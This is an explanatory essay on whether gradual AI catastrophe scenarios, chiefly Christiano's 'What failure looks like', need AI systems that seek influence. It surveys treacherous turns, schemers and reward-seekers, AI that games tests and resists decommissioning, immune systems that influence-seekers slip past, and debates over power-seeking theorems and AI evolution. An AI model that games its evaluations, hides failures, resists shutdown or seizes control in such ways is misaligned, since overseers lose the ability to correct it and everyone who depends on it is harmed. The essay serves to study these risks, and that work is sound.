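# Do slow AI catastrophe stories depend on AI systems that seek influence?

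## Slow-failure stories and where influence-seeking enters them

A slow-failure story describes a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) in which people gradually lose control of their future, while companies, courts and governments keep working and hand more and more tasks to AI systems. These stories are part of the literature on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They emerged as an alternative to a better-known story in which a single machine seizes the world almost overnight.

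Many slow-failure stories still contain AI systems that pursue power for themselves. An influence-seeking pattern is an organisation or a learned policy (the rule for choosing actions that a system acquires in training) that acts to keep and expand its own influence, as an end or as a means. The agentic premise is the assumption that some AI systems in the story pursue influence that nobody meant them to have. Researchers disagree about whether a slow catastrophe needs this premise. If it does, a developer who could reliably keep influence-seekers out of trained systems would prevent the catastrophe. If it doesn't, people could still lose control of the future even if all AI systems were obedient.

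### The sudden takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the overnight version its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One AI project improves so fast that it gains a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), written for an online reading group, summarised this as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gets that far depends on its lead over its rivals, which grows with faster progress. Bostrom also described how such a system could get past its makers' tests by cooperating while it is weak, so that they release it, and then stop cooperating once it is strong enough to win. He called this the treacherous turn.

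In the same guide, Grace included a dissent by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay inside one country or wartime coalition. Their inventors sell or lease them, because a technology is worth more the more widely people use it. He wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. In the comments he added that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output.

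If he was right about this, dangerous AI systems will already be running firms, advising ministers and scheduling police patrols when the trouble starts, rather than sitting in one laboratory. Any story of catastrophe would then have to begin with AI systems in those roles.

### Part I: the proxies come apart

Christiano wrote that story five years later, in the blog post *What failure looks like* (17 March 2019). He assumed that people deploy AI broadly and fail to solve "intent alignment", roughly the problem of building systems that try to do what their operators want. He acknowledged that very fast progress would move his expectations back towards the older picture, with the same problems occurring inside one laboratory.

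Part I starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. Trial and error is of little use for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can score the attempts. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes measurable goals much easier to reach but helps far less with those that are hard to measure.

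Institutions aim their AI systems at proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as reported crime for safety. Proxies work well enough at first, but once optimisation is strong enough, the systems find ways to improve the measure without delivering what it stood for. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and in the end by extortion and theft. Police systems improve the public's reported sense of security by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Legislatures pass laws that seem to address real problems, while citizens find it increasingly hard to perceive the problems at all. Even investors lose out. They own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have changed it.

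People notice some of this and cope for a while by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complicated, designing repairs becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that job to trial and error too, guided by another measurable target. Eventually, Christiano wrote, large-scale attempts at repair run into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". States that seriously slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people argue in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because incomes are rising and what is happening looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. No one can name the day control was lost. Human values end up as one fairly weak force among many.

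### Part II: influence-seekers defect

Part II starts from the claim that influence-seeking patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to gain influence unless competitors or a deliberate effort hold them back. Training an AI system amounts to searching a vast number of policies for those that score well, and an influence-seeking policy would score well because a good score is a route to influence. Christiano did not know how often training would find such policies, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

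In the early years the influence-seekers look like good products. They make money for their owners, offer sensible policy advice so that more people will consult them, and try to help people feel happy. Rewarding AI systems for seeming nice and straightforward doesn't weed out influence-seekers, because seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Society sets up efforts to detect and suppress influence-seeking, which Christiano called immune systems, but these work only while the suppressor has some advantage in understanding over the influence-seekers. Once AI systems outthink people, the immune systems have to run on AI too, and influence-seekers can arise inside them in the same way.

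Some failures do become visible. For example, an automated corporation disappears with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to defend itself when someone detects its bad behaviour and tries to decommission it. Most people grasp the general danger, but nobody can say how large it is, and reducing the world's dependence on AI would be very expensive. A society that is good at catching small failures may also never have a medium-sized one to serve as a warning.

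The turning point comes when society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, an influence-seeking system does best by behaving well. Once that point has passed, it may expect to control more after a collapse than it could by cooperating with existing institutions, so it defects. Christiano guessed that this would happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would malfunction, and the disruption would push others outside the conditions they trained in, causing them to fail too. Frightened people would make everything worse. To people living through it, this might look like an ordinary breakdown of a complicated, brittle system. Christiano thinks it would differ from one because powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterward, and people probably could not get rid of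 them.

He also described a bloodless variant. As police forces, bureaucracies and armies automate, command comes to depend on complex automated systems. Military leaders then issue an order, and the systems don't carry it out. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. At that point, he wrote, "the game may be up". Influence-seekers might achieve the same result legally or through manipulation.

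"Influence" is a mild word for all this, and it misled people. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that a journalist at Vox had taken it to mean social persuasion, and Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. The story is slow compared with Bostrom's, but it need not take a lifetime. Christiano told Shulman that the period in which people could still have changed course might look quite brief from outside, and that an outright robot takeover might follow within something like a year of things going badly wrong.

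The correlated failure drew the most pointed doubts. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, commented that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they have reason to police one another. He pointed out that the world could not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, yet nobody expects that to happen. Wei Dai answered that such things have happened without much coordination, as in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders struck out for themselves at about the same time. He argued that present-day leaders hold back because a coup would gain them little. Ngo conceded that coordination would be fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries, though hard for systems as powerful as companies. On rereading the post later, he became less confident in the scenario, complaining that it did not specify what the automated systems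 actually do or which shocks people could recover from. That complaint seems fair, because Christiano's cascade mixes systems that defect on purpose with systems that merely break, and the second kind of failure does not require influence-seekers.

Daniel Kokotajlo also observed in the same thread that gaming the tests, waiting, and then ignoring orders closely matches Bostrom's sequence of covert preparation, treacherous turn and takeover. So Christiano kept the treacherous turn in Part II, although he moved the danger out of the laboratory and spread it over thousands of systems and several years.

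### Being misaligned and seeking influence

An AI system is misaligned when it doesn't do what its developer or user wants, whether or not it seeks power. Donald Hobson, another commenter under Christiano's post, imagined a system tasked with reducing crime that makes the crime report form longer, so fewer people fill it in and reported crime falls. This system is misaligned, but it needn't try to avoid being switched off, and the police chief can fix the problem by restoring the old form. Christiano's misaligned law enforcement system also seeks influence, and restoring the old form wouldn't fix it because it fights its own decommissioning.

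*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) separates the two ideas in the same way. It lists one claim that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human goals, and a further claim that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. In practice the boundary is blurry, and Christiano himself saw no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all.

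Ngo has distinguished three ways in which AI systems might end up with power over people:

1. They pursue power as a means to some other goal. Resources and self-preservation help with a wide range of goals, so a system might seek them whatever it ultimately aims at, provided that its goals are large enough in scale to benefit.
2. They pursue power as an end in itself, perhaps because training rewarded the accumulation of resources so consistently that the system came to value it.
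3. They gain power without aiming at it, for instance because people hand it over.

Following Christiano, Ngo calls a system influence-seeking if it fits either of the first two descriptions. A program that trades shares brilliantly but has no model of how its trades affect society fits the third. So would a ministry's AI adviser if officials gradually stopped questioning its recommendations. The agentic premise covers the first two descriptions, so anyone who thinks a slow catastrophe can happen without that premise is left with the third.

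The systems in both parts of Christiano's post are equally agentic and general, according to Sam Clarke, who wrote a short summary of it. Clarke had at first matched these routes to the two parts, as had many readers, including Ngo, taking Part I to be about passive tools and Part II about scheming agents. On his corrected reading, the parts differ in the goal the systems learn. In Part I they learn to produce high scores when people wanted help, while in Part II they learn to seek influence and behave well only until they no longer have to. A capable system that pursues high scores might well seek power to get them, so Part I as Christiano intended it is not a clean example of catastrophe without influence-seekers. Getting a clean example requires removing the influence-seekers from the story and seeing what remains.

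### Four jobs for influence-seeking AI

Influence-seeking AI could do four separate jobs in a slow-failure story, and a story might need it for one of them and not for the others. It could

1. start the drift, by setting the loss of human control in motion;
2. oppose correction, by hiding problems and resisting repairs;
3. make the final loss irreversible;
4. take power from all people, and not only from most of them.

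Part II of Christiano's "What failure looks like" hardly uses influence-seeking to explain why institutions adopt AI. By the time the influence-seekers matter, institutions have already adopted AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and Christiano notes that the problems of Part I already plague this world. Influence-seekers speed up adoption by being useful, but an equally useful system that didn't seek influence would speed it up just as much.

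AI systems in both parts resist correction. A police system that optimises for few complaints will work against a reform that lets more complaints through, even if it does not seek power. The influence-seekers in Part II are harder to correct. A proxy optimiser resists repairs that would worsen its score, whereas an influence-seeker has a reason to resist any repair that would reduce its influence, and it will look for flaws in whatever test people devise. How much harder this makes correction depends on how good the tests are and whether people can still understand the results.

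Part II relies heavily on influence-seekers to make the catastrophe permanent. Without them, the correlated failure would be a terrible accident that might kill a great many people, but the survivors could try to rebuild. If influence-seekers are involved, the survivors also face opponents that benefit from the damage. Part I ends in a permanent loss too, but Christiano says less there about what makes it permanent. He later wrote that misaligned power-seeking is also the main way that outcome gets locked in.

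The fourth job is easiest to see in the bloodless variant, where the people who lose control are generals and heads of government, whom one would expect to fare best. The powerful also lose something in Part I, where investors live among advisers who deceive them, but they stay alive and rich and keep some influence over events. In the exchange with Shulman, Christiano said that where badly specified goals are the only problem, he did not regard robot armies as a short-term concern, because people can probably build systems that really do avoid killing anyone. He thought that fear of an AI that kills everybody should be based on systems that acquire their own aims in training.

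Christiano's story therefore needs the agentic premise mostly at the end. Its opening chapters would run much the same without it.

### How researchers sorted the stories

In August 2020 Clarke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

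| Scenario | What respondents read, in brief | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile system quickly becomes capable of world domination | 10–12.5% |
| Part II | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause extinction or the loss of all human influence | 10–12.5% |
| Part I | AIs pursue easy-to-measure goals, and people permanently lose some influence | 10–12.5% |
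| War | AI makes a war between humans worse | 10–12.5% |
| Misuse | Someone uses AI to cause the catastrophe on purpose | 10–12.5% |
| Other | Anything else | 20% |

Clarke and colleagues published only the range of the median estimates for the five named scenarios, and because these are medians they don't add up to 100%. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", which suggests a shift away from the overnight story, although some may have lowered it because they came to expect that another disaster would come first.

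In their survey, Clarke and colleagues described Part II as a loss of *all* influence and Part I as a loss of *some*, and they told respondents to exclude from Part I any case where Part II or "Superintelligence" also occurred. Nominally, the Part I figure therefore measures belief in a catastrophe from proxies alone. But a respondent could give Part I a high probability and still suppose, as Christiano did, that its systems would keep power by seeking it. So the survey can't settle whether Part I depends on influence-seeking, and the researchers advised readers to treat even their main findings with caution.

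Two years after that questionnaire, the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), which sorts the stories by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. The technical cause is either that feedback in training rewarded the wrong thing or that the system learned a goal that fitted the training data but produced the wrong behavior in new situations. The path to catastrophe bears directly on the agentic premise. On one path, a misaligned system seeks power because power helps it achieve its goals. On the other, the danger comes from complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop or replace.

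The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) puts Part II on the power-seeking path. It puts Part I on the interaction path, together with Andrew Critch's "production web", a story in which automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer stop them. The DeepMind researchers found Christiano's original post ambiguous and noticed that his later comments pointed towards power-seeking. But they analysed a version of Part I without power-seeking, because many people read the story that way and because that version differed most from the others.

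The DeepMind team found the story weaker without influence-seekers, because it is less believable that people would fail to solve the problems if they faced no adversary. Perhaps people could keep making acceptable proxies, with AI improving their reasoning as they went. But the team also credited Part I with describing failures that already happen, in scientific malpractice and on social media, which other stories did not. Part II has a convincing adversary, but in 2022 the team saw limited evidence that machine-learning systems developed power-seeking, and they asked why governments wouldn't keep humans in charge of military decisions.

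The team's best guess in *Clarifying AI X-risk* was that, if misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, the most likely cause is a system that plans towards an unintended goal, seeks power and hides the fact. This was not a finding against the path through many interacting systems, which the researchers said they had not analysed very much. Their chart had only question marks for cases where interacting systems go wrong because they learned the wrong goals.

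The two worries are still classified separately. The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It lists threats to human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside the effects of AI on jobs, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

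## The view that the final loss of control needs AI that seeks influence

A society whose AI systems all pursue bad proxies may still be able to recover. A police AI that hides complaints has no reason to stop the tax office from switching off its own AI, so long as the number of complaints stays the same. People can sometimes repair one institution while the others are still broken, and a recession or a change of government might push them to try. Those who think the final loss of control needs influence-seekers believe that people lose these chances for good only if some AI systems work to take them away. Christiano wrote that entrenched influence-seekers could cause "a rapid phase transition" from the world of Part I to a much worse one, in which humans have no control at all.

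For this to happen, training has to produce influence-seekers although nobody asked for them, and society has to become unable to weed them out.

### How training could select for influence-seeking

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group trains an AI system to negotiate with its suppliers. Training tries many slightly different policies and keeps those that produce low prices and satisfied managers. One policy aims to get good supplies at a fair price. Another aims to become the system that the hospital keeps and eventually trusts with a larger budget. If both policies reflect a good understanding of the situation, they produce the same contracts and the same helpful reports, because a negotiating system keeps its place by getting good contracts. Training selects policies only by these contracts and reports, so it has no basis for selecting the first policy over the second.

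For this argument, a policy "aims" at influence if it reliably picks the actions that bring it influence, whether or not the system has anything like a human desire.

Christiano said in a comment under his post that he was more worried about influence-seeking that emerges inside a system by selection, with randomness at the lowest level, than about instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the older argument that a system will seek power as a means to whatever goal it has. On Christiano's account, influence-seeking can emerge without an engineer specifying a goal for which power is useful, as long as the search turns up a policy that seeks influence and the scoring fails to remove it.

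Selection makes influence-seeking harder to prevent. If influence-seeking came only from badly chosen goals, developers could add a penalty for grabbing resources. Under selection, that penalty becomes one more part of the score. An influence-seeking policy will comply for as long as grabbing resources would get it replaced, and developers can learn little from good scores about what it will do after that.

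Christiano's one reason to expect many such policies was that a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the designers intend is a narrow target. He thought it possible, though less likely, that training would produce influence-seekers almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He also said the worry doesn't depend on the details of machine learning. It applies equally to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and to engineers who tinker with an automated company until it performs better. He thought it might help to avoid training a whole system end to end on its final results, because people would then understand more of its reasoning.

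### Immune systems

The immune systems in Christiano's story would include tests before release, audits and police work. The people running them have what he called an epistemic advantage only if they know or work out something the influence-seeker has not allowed for.

A weak test of AI systems can be worse than no test, because the systems that are best at passing it gain influence. Christiano's warning about rewarding systems that "seem nice" follows this pattern, and tax inspections can too. An inspector who compares a restaurant's receipts with the amount of flour it bought can catch an owner who hid sales but didn't think of the flour. Once he knows that she checks the flour, he buys some of it for cash. Her inspections still catch careless cheats, but the careful ones pass and can show the bank a clean inspection record.

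Christiano expected the inspectors to gradually lose their advantage, partly because a more complicated world offers more ways to gain influence, all of which they have to watch. Once the inspectors are AI systems too, an influence-seeker among them is better placed than one outside, since it can decide which other influence-seekers to let through.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the immune system. Suppose influence-seekers start with 0.01% of all the influence that AI systems hold. In each round, developers retrain their systems, institutions decide which ones to use more, and the influence-seekers' share grows 5% faster than that of the other systems.

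The ratio of their influence to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by 5% each round. After 100 rounds they hold about 1.3% of the total and still look marginal. They reach half after about 189 rounds (ln(9,999) / ln(1.05)).

If an immune system removes a fraction *d* of the influence-seekers' influence each round, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.05 × (1 − *d*) per round. It shrinks only if that factor is below 1, which requires *d* to exceed 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. Removing 6% per round is enough to shrink the ratio slowly, but removing 3% only delays the influence-seekers, who then need about 502 rounds to reach half. The people running the weaker immune system might think it was working for a long time, because it would keep catching offenders.

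The starting share matters less than losing the epistemic advantage. If influence-seekers began at one in a million, a hundred times rarer, they would still reach half in about 283 rounds when unopposed. If, from the original starting share, the immune system removes 6% per round for 100 rounds and then only 3% as the influence-seekers get cleverer, they still reach half at around round 674.

The removal also has to be selective. A test that removes 5% of honest and dishonest systems alike doesn't change the ratio between them. So *d* stands for the extra share of influence-seekers that the immune system removes, compared with other systems, and it depends on being able to tell the two apart.

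The model leaves out most of what people disagree about. It assumes the 5% advantage, but the argument has to show that an advantage exists. It also holds the advantage constant and ignores any new influence-seekers that training might add each round. Neither side learns, except where the illustration assumes it does. The model spreads influence smoothly over many systems, whereas in practice one developer may replace a model that runs in millions of copies, changing the shares abruptly. The threshold of one half is arbitrary because the danger also depends on what the systems control. A small share that included the army could be enough, while even a large share might be harmless if it consisted of shopping assistants.

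### Reward-seekers, influence-seekers and schemers

Christiano says little in his post about what an influence-seeking policy would look like in a modern AI system. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has worked on a more precise version of the selection argument. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) starts from "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that affect what it does. A simple one might make a robot grab rubbish whenever it sees some. A pattern has influence to the extent that the AI would act differently without it. One could in principle measure this by removing the pattern and calculating how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change.

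The model predicts that training favours patterns whose behaviour causes them to gain influence. To apply it, one draws a graph of causes and effects. For an AI that learns to write code, the graph might run from passing tests and scoring well with an automated grader, through reward, to influence over how the AI behaves once deployed. One then places a possible motivation on the graph and asks how strongly training would select for an AI that pursued it. If some tests contain mistakes, an AI that wants reward will pass those too, and so earn more reward than an AI that wants only to pass correct tests. When the reward is flawed in this way, the motivation the developers intended is not the one that training favours most.

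Three kinds of motivation are fittest under this model. Fitness-seekers want reward, selection itself, or something close to it. Schemers want some later result and treat selection as a means to it. The third kind is a mix of narrower drives that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026) stresses that all three motivate the same behaviour in training, at least where there is a single best way to behave, but may lead to very different behaviour afterwards.

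Which of them training produces then depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, the factors other than scores that make one pattern more likely than another. There are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. But a schemer needs the extra reasoning that it should pursue selection only while this serves its real goal. If training never exercises that reasoning, the system may lose it and come to pursue selection for its own sake. It would then seek influence as an end rather than a means, even though nobody rewarded the change.

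Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) uses this model to distinguish types that earlier writing had lumped together, three of which matter most here. In the table, an episode is a set of actions that share one reward.

| Type | What it pursues | What it does if offered high reward for visible misconduct | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward on the current episode | Takes the reward and gives itself away | To the end of the episode |
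| Deployment-influence seeker | Being the pattern that does the work once the AI is in use | Declines, so that developers will still deploy it | Usually through deployment |
| Schemer | A later result that deployment would help it reach | Usually declines, for the same reason | Often decades or more |

The offer in the third column is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully give an AI control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so even though it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency. The test therefore makes reward-seekers fairly easy to notice if they believe the offer, but Mallen warns that they may not.

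The difficulty is that developers want a useful product, so they retrain the system until it stops failing the test. This may produce an AI that does what they intended, but it may also produce one that has learned to disbelieve honest tests, or replace the reward-seeker with a deployment-influence seeker, which passes because it wants to pass. Mallen describes a triple bind in which a company can deploy a visibly misaligned system, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. In Christiano's account, the danger grows as influence-seekers learn to escape notice, whereas here developers repeatedly notice something wrong and carry on because the work is too valuable to give up. That fits a slow-failure story fairly well, since institutions in these stories adopt systems whose faults they partly know.

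"Influence" has a narrower meaning in Mallen's work than in Christiano's, and the two are easy to confuse. Mallen's deployment-influence seeker aims to shape what the AI does in use, which is a far more limited aim than commanding armies. Reviewing software indefinitely might satisfy such a system, as long as nobody replaced it.

Mallen gives several reasons to think it might not stay content. Total power would protect it from ever being replaced. A system that is already in use, and can't gain much more influence in the short run, may give more weight to any slight interest it has in the long run. And short-sighted goals may not survive reflection, because a system with long-term goals has more reason to preserve them. Mallen presents these as informal arguments. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) suggests a remedy: developers could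 satisfy an AI's unintended wants when this is easy to do. Such a want is no more dangerous in itself than human hunger, but it becomes dangerous if the AI's best way to satisfy it is to get around the developers. *Fitness-Seekers* allows for such bargains too, but warns that further selection may eventually favour systems that will settle only for the most important and safety-critical work.

The newer theory makes the first half of Christiano's case more precise by explaining how selection could favour a pattern that protects its own position. The second half, that such a pattern would let civilisation collapse to protect that position, remains much less certain.

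### Whether gradual training keeps influence-seekers out

The hospital example compared two finished, sophisticated policies. Real training modifies a working policy a little at a time, and Christiano saw this as a reason for reassurance. A system might learn to do roughly the right thing while it is still too simple for influence-seeking to be useful. Decent behaviour would then have an advantage by the time the system could scheme effectively, because it developed first.

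He answered that training eventually reaches systems that are sophisticated enough. If such a system still has an imperfect grasp of the goal, a small change that makes it slightly more interested in influence would raise its score as much as a small change that improves its grasp of the goal.

The answer shows that the head start doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that the second change is as likely as the first. That depends on what the system is like by then. This path-dependence is an acknowledged limit of the behavioral selection model. An AI that gets caught cheating early in training may stop trying that kind of cheating altogether, and so never discover a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Many current models probably finish training without learning some tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. If motivations form mostly in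 this way, the behavioral selection model will predict them poorly.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a rival account that adds to the reassurance. On this account, a language model first learns from human writing to simulate many different characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, that later training starts from something like a helpful person in a story, and the space of all possible policies matters much less than Christiano's argument suggests. Fiction and history also contain many ambitious people who behaved well until they gained power, but developers would at least have some idea of which character they were trying to get.

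Defenders of the selection argument reply that this inheritance may fade. *The behavioral selection model* predicts that imitation of human text will matter less as developers optimise behaviour harder, and that narrow habits will give way to general motives when an AI faces many unfamiliar tasks. Both are forecasts about how much training of a certain kind future systems will receive. Mallen has since added that the model omits reflection, by which an AI might revise its own motivations, and that reflection could turn out to be their main cause. That would weaken the selection argument as a prediction, but it would not be a reason to expect safer motivations.

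### What the power-seeking theorems leave unproved

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises attempts to prove that AI will seek power. He distinguishes three claims that people tend to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
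- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and he argues that the theorems establish weaker or different claims.

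His main example is a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the total reward that the best policy could collect starting from *s*, R is the reward for being in *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. An agent has power if it is well placed to get whatever it might turn out to want. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent has at least as much power in situations with more options, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Being shut down is a single state that leads nowhere else, so avoiding it is better under most shuffles.

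Thorstad replies with an invented place called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents would go there and stay. One might object that a clever agent would realise that Dreamland's states are much alike, but this implies that the number of states never mattered, so the argument about shutdown fails too. If one accepts the result instead, the threat can easily be fixed by telling the agent about Dreamland.

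Thorstad's underlying, more general complaint, which he calls designer neutrality, is that shuffling rewards treats developers as if they chose at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but we can infer nothing from this about what a person of ordinary decency will do. He also objects that the theorems model agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but with a very simple psychology and no moral motivation.

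Christiano's remark that many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target, is a counting argument of the kind that Thorstad rejects. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to the core of the selection argument, where Christiano assumes that developers try hard to choose well and argues that they can't see what they are choosing. Thorstad directs his criticism at the theorems and leaves open whether less formal arguments might succeed.

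His demand for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit still applies, but a slow-failure story can meet part of it because no single system in Part II needs to aim to control the whole world. If thousands of systems each refuse to give back the part they control, people may lose everything even though no system aimed at that. But each system would also have to be indifferent enough to people to accept that result, and selection for good scores doesn't obviously produce that much indifference.

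### Breeding AI and letting it evolve

In a related argument, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks compared AI development with evolution in 2023. He argued that competing AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and new ones inherit features from old ones. Those are the standard minimal conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), answer that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so dogs are now mostly meek and obedient. They argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. People decided which AI systems to build and release; GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Competition between companies needn't change this. Airlines competed for decades while flying became safer, because passengers and regulators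 demanded it. Domestication removes the reason to expect selfishness by default, though it doesn't guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a clever AI could work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. They agree that a selfish system with enough understanding of its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they call the argument nearly circular, because the system must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. For evolution to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever reacting effectively.

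This reply works better against Hendrycks than against Christiano, whose account doesn't require selfishness to build up over generations. In his account, the first influence-seekers arise by chance within a single training process, and the scoring fails to remove them. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside deception that arises without selfishness building up over generations. Their comparison with airlines also works less well here, because a crash is hard to miss, while a system that behaves well until it no longer has to will have an excellent safety record up to that point.

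In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In ecosystem scenarios, they write, even very simple digital organisms reliably evolve cheating and parasitism. Their main objection to the comparison with dogs, quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), is that farmers select animals for things like milk or fur, which don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, thereby "closing the very gap that enables human control". That gap is much the same as Christiano's epistemic advantage.

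Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. The example is weak because, as he and Friederich pointed out, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, so it could not even in principle adjust its behavior to satisfy the people testing it. His further point, that a desire for dominance needs a source and does not follow from intelligence alone, is more serious, but it again leaves open whether training supplies such a desire.

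The exchange continued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious harm. This principle concerns what to do about influence-seekers, not whether training will produce them. They also objected that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward traits alone. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), replied that breeders have always judged animals this way, and for thousands of years knew nothing of genetics. Boudry is right about breeders, but an AI system might know which traits people are selecting for, whereas dogs did not.

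Boudry also denies that a language model can deceive in the full sense, because it gains nothing by deceiving. In biology, a deceiver's genes spread if the trick works, but a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. The behavioral selection model places the feedback in the training and testing that decide which patterns survive into the deployed model. A pattern that fools the testers does spread in that sense, whether or not this counts as an interest.

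Both sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues compare trying to eradicate them to using antibiotics, which favour resistant bacteria unless they kill all of them. Boudry accepts that such systems would be hard to eradicate but expects a standoff, as with computer viruses, which have circulated for decades without bringing down civilisation. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that people would have docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones. This defence works only if the systems doing the hunting really are docile.

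## The view that badly aimed AI is enough

A middle position in the debate is that AI could deprive people of their future even if training never produces systems that seek influence. It could be enough for institutions to fill up with systems that pursue the wrong goals, like the police AI that aims for fewer complaints instead of safer streets. The view includes the misalignment in Christiano's story but doesn't depend on the scheming.

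Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, found a gap in this position. AI systems don't wipe out humanity in Part I, so it counts as an existential catastrophe only if people can no longer undo the situation it describes. Christiano said little about what would cause this lock-in.

### Five ways to get stuck

Clarke spent about 70 hours on the problem and proposed five mechanisms. They operate in a world where AI already does a very large share of the economy's work and developers can get it to pursue goals that are easy to measure, but not goals that are hard to measure.

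| Mechanism | How it keeps badly aimed AI in place | Clarke's example |
|---|---|---|
| Collective action | Anyone who gives up the AI alone loses profits, votes or a promotion | A police chief keeps a cheap but biased prediction algorithm, because reported crime might rise without it |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the AI lobby against limits on it | Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government as regulators considered new rules in 2019 |
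| Ambiguity | The measured numbers keep improving, so critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong | The argument over whether capitalism is good or bad in the long run |
| Dependency | Society can't function without the AI, and people lose the skills to replace it | Electricity |
| Opposition | The AI systems hide the problem or resist changes | Recommender algorithms that make their users' views more extreme |

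Opposition is the only mechanism that requires the AI itself to resist. In the first four, people do all the resisting. The police chief, for example, would keep even a completely passive AI to protect his career.

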